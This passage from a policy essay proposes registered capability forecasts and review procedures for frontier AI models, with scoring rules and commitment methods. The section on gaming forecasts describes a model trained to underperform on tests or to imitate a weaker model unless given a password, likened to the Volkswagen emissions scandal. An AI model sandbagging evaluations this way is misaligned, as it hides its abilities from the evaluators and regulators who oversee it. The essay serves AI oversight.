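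Anthropic introduced the test in the same document that reported Mythos Preview's results. Before that, it had published no expected score, tolerance range, or rule for choosing among the three breakpoints. It also did not specify a slope ratio or distance from the line that would require it to hold a review. The doubling in its policy refers to acceleration caused by AI, so a ratio of 4.3 could not trigger anything until someone had judged whether AI had caused the acceleration.

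The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of any model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, but it didn't define that phrase in index points. Before the test existed, early signs of the model's strength during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use on 24 February. The review was a sensible response to a surprising checkpoint, but it was entirely at the company's discretion.

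The baseline was also different, because a trend line through past models' scores doesn't account for how the next model is trained. Anthropic's staff knew the training recipe. They may have predicted the final score almost exactly or been astonished by it, and a result 5.8 points above the line is compatible with either.

Anthropic could have registered a trend forecast in February with the data it already had. Extending its trend line to early April gives an expected score of about 155. With a scatter of 1.5 points around the line, the tolerance range would have been roughly 150 to 160. The company would also have had to set in advance the list of benchmarks, the date assigned to each model and the score that required a review. Mythos Preview, at about 161, would have counted as a surprise, unlike Opus 4.7.

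Anthropic's July chart still shows the line fitted before Mythos Preview, so outsiders can calculate an expected score for any future model from its release date. Anthropic would need to add a tolerance range and a review trigger to turn that expected score into a registered forecast.

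## What the review examines and how a forecast can be gamed

When a score falls outside its tolerance range, someone has to find out why and decide what happens to the model. *Certified Safe* leaves most of this to its board's judgment. The procedure in the table combines known ways to check a surprising score and is not an established protocol. The easiest checks come first because many surprises will have an ordinary cause.

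| Step | What closes the review | What escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check for grading errors, leaked answers and cheating | The corrected score is within range | The corrected score is still outside |
| 2. Repeat the test on new tasks | The new score is within range | The new score is also outside |
| 3. Separate elicitation from the model | Elicitation explains the miss, and existing safeguards cover the model at its best | The model itself gained more than forecast |
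| 4. Look for the cause in the training recipe | Nothing yet | No explanation holds up |
| 5. Test related dangerous capabilities | Nothing yet | A score near a danger threshold, or another surprise |
| 6. Revise the forecast and test it | The new predictions come true, and step 5 found no danger | The new predictions fail |
| 7. Decide whether to continue | The company continues, with safeguards that match the results | It pauses until it has adequate safeguards |

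### Faults and luck

When reviewers find a fault, they should correct the score, compare it with the forecast range again, and keep investigating if it is still outside. In the Larch example, the extra working time explained only 4 of the 19 points by which Larch 2 beat its forecast. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the results that matched their forecasts, because a broken tool could lower an unusually good model's score into the forecast range.

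To find out whether answers leaked into the training data, reviewers can write new tasks and test both models on the old and new sets. Suppose Larch 1 scores 40 percent on each set, which suggests that they are equally hard. If Larch 2 scores 67 percent on the old tasks and 54 percent on the new ones, it has probably memorised some solutions, and 54 percent is within the range forecast for it. If a model cheated, discounting the successes it got by cheating may be enough to judge the forecast, but someone still has to investigate why it cheated.

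New tasks also correct for luck in which questions the test happened to include. If forecast error and this luck are the only causes of a miss, luck accounts on average for this much of it:

miss × s_test² / (s_test² + s_forecast²)

Suppose the forecast error is 6 points and a model scores 20 points above its forecast of 50 percent. On a 40-question test, luck would account for about 13 of those points, so a retest would probably come out only 7 points above the forecast. On a 500-question test, luck would account for about 2. The retest score should replace the first score, which was reviewed only because it was extreme.

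### Looking for the cause

If the two-by-two comparison of models and scaffolds traces the miss to a new scaffold, the developer understood its training recipe well enough. Otherwise the reviewers have to find when the ability rose during training. If the developer saved 15 evenly spaced checkpoints, testing the middle one shows which half of the run contains the rise, and four such tests narrow it down to one of 16 intervals, provided the ability rose only once.

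That interval points to a training stage, but the company still has to test its explanation. If Larch 2 improved because it learned to run its own code and check the output, then blocking code execution should lower its score far more than Larch 1's. If both scores fall by about the same amount, the explanation is probably wrong.

A good explanation also helps testers know where to look for danger, such as hacking in the Larch example. Without one, they have to search more widely, including for risks that nobody has listed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, and none scored above 10 percent on commitment to such a search.

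In the sixth step, the company registers new forecasts for tests it has not yet run. The forecasts should cover different kinds of tasks, so that the company can't succeed just by extending a curve.

Reviewers should not report to the people whose product is awaiting review. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve policies they assessed a zero for involving internal auditors, although one company, G42, commits to annual external audits. They assessed only published documents, so actual practice may be better or worse.

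### Responses to small, large and repeated misses

The following scale is also a proposal, not existing practice. It uses Larch 2's registered limits of 46, 58 and 63 percent.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Small miss: above 58, up to 63 | Complete the first two steps within days and continue if they explain the miss; otherwise go on to step 3 |
| Large miss: above 63 | Complete all the steps before release or wider internal use; inform an outside auditor |
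| Large miss, with a dangerous ability near its threshold | Also pause training until the safeguards match the ability |
| Low miss: below 46 | Check for faults and try better elicitation; keep the safeguards chosen for the forecast |
| Repeated misses in the same direction | Review the forecasting method and take smaller steps between tests |

Smaller steps help because a company that can't predict its models' capabilities can at least limit how far each model goes beyond the last. If it had planned to increase compute tenfold, it could stop to test after each doubling.

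The company also has to decide in advance what happens if a review takes longer than planned. Managers have a reason to stall if the model goes on sale automatically after 30 days, whereas keeping the restrictions until the review is finished encourages them to provide staff and data.

### How a developer could avoid reviews

The easiest way to avoid a review is to declare a range so wide that no plausible result falls outside it. Forecasting high also works if only scores above the forecast range delay a release. If the Larch company had forecast 65 percent, give or take 6 points, its model's score of 67 would have looked like a success.

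*Certified Safe* expects developers to forecast honestly because a forecast that is too high makes them pay for security they don't need, and one that is too low risks a pause in training or closer scrutiny. These incentives should work for abilities that determine the level of security, such as hacking. They do little for a school mathematics test, where a developer could inflate its forecast without paying for more security. A company that already has the strongest security would also pay nothing extra for a high forecast.

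A regulator could also use the burden of safeguards to discourage wide ranges, by basing requirements on the top of the range. A developer that declared a range of 35 to 70 percent on a hacking test would then need safeguards for a model that scores 70 percent.

Without a regulator, neither cost is certain. A company might still forecast carefully to plan its own security, but it could also forecast high to impress investors, or low so that its model seems to exceed expectations. A law can partly make up for the lack of a regulator. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that wrote its review trigger into the framework might face a fine for ignoring it. But if the review would cost $2 million, paying the fine would be cheaper,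 and the company could avoid the risk of a fine by leaving the trigger out.

A developer can also choose tests on which scores rise smoothly and leave out those on which scores tend to jump. An outside body should therefore choose some of the tests. *Certified Safe* recommends that regulators build their own private tests and repeat a random or secret sample of the developer's experiments. The developer can't forecast its model's score on a test it knows nothing about, so the regulator could give it a description and a few sample questions.

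Tuning the model to match its forecast is the hardest trick to detect. A company could pick the checkpoint whose score comes closest to the forecast, or train the model to do worse on the test. If this makes the model worse at hacking, the public may benefit, but the result no longer shows whether the company understood its training recipe. If the model only appears worse during the test, the result is dangerously misleading because it understates the model's ability.

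*Certified Safe* compares this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company installed software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. Developers can similarly train a language model to imitate a weaker one unless the user enters a password. Regulators therefore need to know that the model they test is the one customers get. Volkswagen's deception came out when an employee defied instructions and told regulators about the software, and the blueprint recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in AI companies.

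### Scoring the forecasts

Researchers who evaluate forecasts use *proper scoring rules*, under which forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they really believe. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain one for ranges, called the interval score:

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

Here *u* and *l* are the top and bottom of the range, and *d* is the distance by which the result falls outside it (zero if it falls inside). The forecaster allows a chance α of a miss, so a 95 percent range has α = 0.05, and each point by which the result falls outside it adds 40 to the score. Lower scores are better.

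Suppose a developer expects its model to score 50 percent on a 500-question test, with a total standard deviation of 6.4 points. Its honest 95 percent range is 50 ± 12.5. The last column gives the average score if forecast errors follow a bell curve.

| Declared range | Score if the result is 55 | Score if the result is 67 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 to 56 (too narrow) | 12 | 452 | 60 |
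| 37.5 to 62.5 (honest) | 25 | 205 | 30 |
| 25 to 75 (too wide) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The wide range scores worse on average because its width counts against it every time. But it scores best if the result is 67, and the narrow one scores best if the result is 55. A regulator therefore has to average the scores over many forecasts to tell which developers declare honest ranges.

Until the 2018/2019 season, the organisers of FluSight, an American influenza forecasting challenge, used a scoring rule that gave full credit for probability placed close to the result. Bracher and colleagues point out that this rule is not proper, meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has a 25 percent chance of scoring 49 percent, a 50 percent chance of scoring 50 percent and a 25 percent chance of scoring 51 percent, and the rule credits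 all the probability within one point of the result. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly and the model scores 49 percent, the probability on 51 percent earns no credit. Claiming to be certain of 50 percent earns full credit whichever of the three scores occurs.

Even a proper scoring rule works only if the score matters enough to the developer. *Certified Safe* proposes punishing bad forecasts with delays, but a regulator could also charge a fee for each point of the interval score. In the example above, declaring the wide range instead of the honest one adds 20 points to the score on average. It also removes a 2.5 percent chance of a needless $2 million review, which saves the developer $50,000 on average. The developer would therefore lose money by widening its range only if the fee were more than $2,500 per point. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops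 scoring rules for forecasters who, like this developer, have a stake in the decision that follows.

Publishing a league table of developers would create another problem, because forecasters who want to come first have reason to exaggerate their confidence, as *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80 percent chance, and her rival reports 90 percent. If she reports 80 percent, she wins only if the event doesn't happen. She believes she can raise her chance of winning from 20 to 80 percent by reporting 91 percent instead, because she would then win if the event happens.

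### When the forecaster can change the result

Most research on scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the recipient of the forecast can influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. Neither assumption holds here, because the developer trains the model and the regulator can interrupt the run. A conditional forecast partly addresses this by giving a separate prediction for each action the regulator might take. For example, a developer could register one range for the planned run and another for a run with less biological data.

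A forecast can also change the result without any dishonesty. Suppose a developer reports a chance *p* that its model will cross a hacking threshold, and a higher report makes it remove more hacking material from the training data:

actual chance = 0.6 − 0.5p

A report of 60 percent would lower the actual chance to 30 percent. Only a report of 40 percent would be accurate. Under the Brier score, which is proper in ordinary cases, the developer would do best on average by reporting 42.5 percent, even though that would make the actual chance about 39 percent.

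*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that better scoring rules can bring the highest-scoring report as close as desired to the accurate one if the question has a yes-or-no answer and the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. The paper proves that this is impossible with more than two possible outcomes, as with a benchmark score. In its simulations, the prediction error was often more than 5 to 10 percent.

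Preventing deliberate manipulation requires audits as well as scores. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcome, and constructed rules that avoid this in a model with audits. Preventing manipulation through payments alone may be expensive. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) describes earlier work in which the cost could be up to *n* times as high with *n* forecasters. A company that pays staff for accurate forecasts should therefore keep them out of decisions about training and checkpoints.

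### Keeping a forecast secret without changing it

Belfield warns that competitors might use such disclosures to release their own models first, so a company needs a way to commit to its forecast without revealing it too early.

A developer can leave a sealed copy of its forecast with an auditor. The auditor can read the forecast, reject it if it is too vague, and make sure there is only one. Everyone else has to trust the auditor to be honest and keep the forecast secret. For a government depository, *Certified Safe* suggests exemptions from freedom-of-information requests and a waiting period before officials can join an AI company. Belfield adds that giving sensitive information to a government should not raise the competition-law concerns that sharing it privately with selected competitors might.

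A *cryptographic hash* requires less trust. It is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a document. Changing a single digit of the document produces a different string, and with a secure method nobody can feasibly find another document that gives the same string. The company publishes the string before training and the document afterwards, and anyone can check that they match. The document should include a long random number, because otherwise a competitor that guessed the wording could hash every possible score from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

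A company could still cheat by publishing ten hashes for ten different forecasts and revealing only the one that came true. To prevent this, an independent registry could accept only one hash for each named training run and count a forecast as failed if the company never reveals it.

Delayed publication is the simplest method, but on its own it depends entirely on the company's word, and companies don't always publish what they promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

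| Method | What it proves | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed deposit | To the auditor, what the company forecast and when | For outsiders, whether the auditor is reliable |
| Published hash | To anyone, that the revealed document is unchanged since the hash appeared | Whether there were other forecasts, and whether the company will reveal this one |
| Delayed publication alone | What the company now claims to have forecast | When it made the forecast |

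A company can easily combine all three methods by depositing the forecast, publishing its hash the same day, and releasing the document with the model. None of these methods proves that training had not already begun. The auditor would need access to the training records to verify that.

### Three objections

One objection to relying on surprises is that they reveal a jump only after it has happened. Stelling and colleagues raise this objection to Google DeepMind's framework, which calls for a new risk assessment when an updated model shows a material increase in performance. They argue that a jump may already be too large for the company's safeguards by the time anyone notices it, so tests should be frequent and run at fixed intervals.

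A company can do both. Google DeepMind combined regular tests with a check for exceptional gains in version 2.0 of its framework, and Google's report on its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) models describes extra tests for when the company expects such gains. A registered forecast also lets the company choose safeguards before training starts, based on the top of the forecast range. But the objection is still partly right. With tests every four weeks, a jump would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, and staff might already be using the model. A review can stop further training or release, but it can't undo a theft or an accident that has already happened.

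Gradual progress never triggers a review, so the scheme still needs danger thresholds, but forecasts can trigger those thresholds earlier. Suppose a company's models score 40, 52, 64 and 76 percent on a hacking test, exactly as forecast, and the danger threshold is 70 percent. With a range of 13 points either way, the third model's forecast would run from 51 to 77 percent, so a rule that compared the top of the range with the threshold would require stronger safeguards before that model's training began.

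Small misses can also add up. If every model scores 5 points above its forecast and the total spread is 6.4, no single miss comes close to the cut-off of 12.5. The company can keep a running total of the standardised misses and divide it by the square root of the number of models. If the misses are independent, the result has the same cut-off of 1.96 as a single standardised miss, and in this example it would exceed that at the seventh model. Five low forecasts in a row would give an earlier warning, but the running total also works when an occasional model scores below its forecast.

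The last objection is that people will ignore frequent alarms. This problem is more serious when more of the alarms are false. In the cost example, where one release in ten contained a jump, about a third of reviews would find one with the lowest-cost cut-off of 5.3 points, and three-quarters would with a cut-off of 12.5. If only one release in 50 contained a jump, the lowest-cost cut-off would be higher, but only one review in five would find a jump.

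People might well accept those odds if most alarms took little work to handle. The first two steps could start automatically, so that managers hear about a surprise only if a retest confirms it. The company should also record every alarm, its cause and the checks reviewers made. An auditor could then see whether the alarms had really been false or whether staff had begun to close reviews without investigating.
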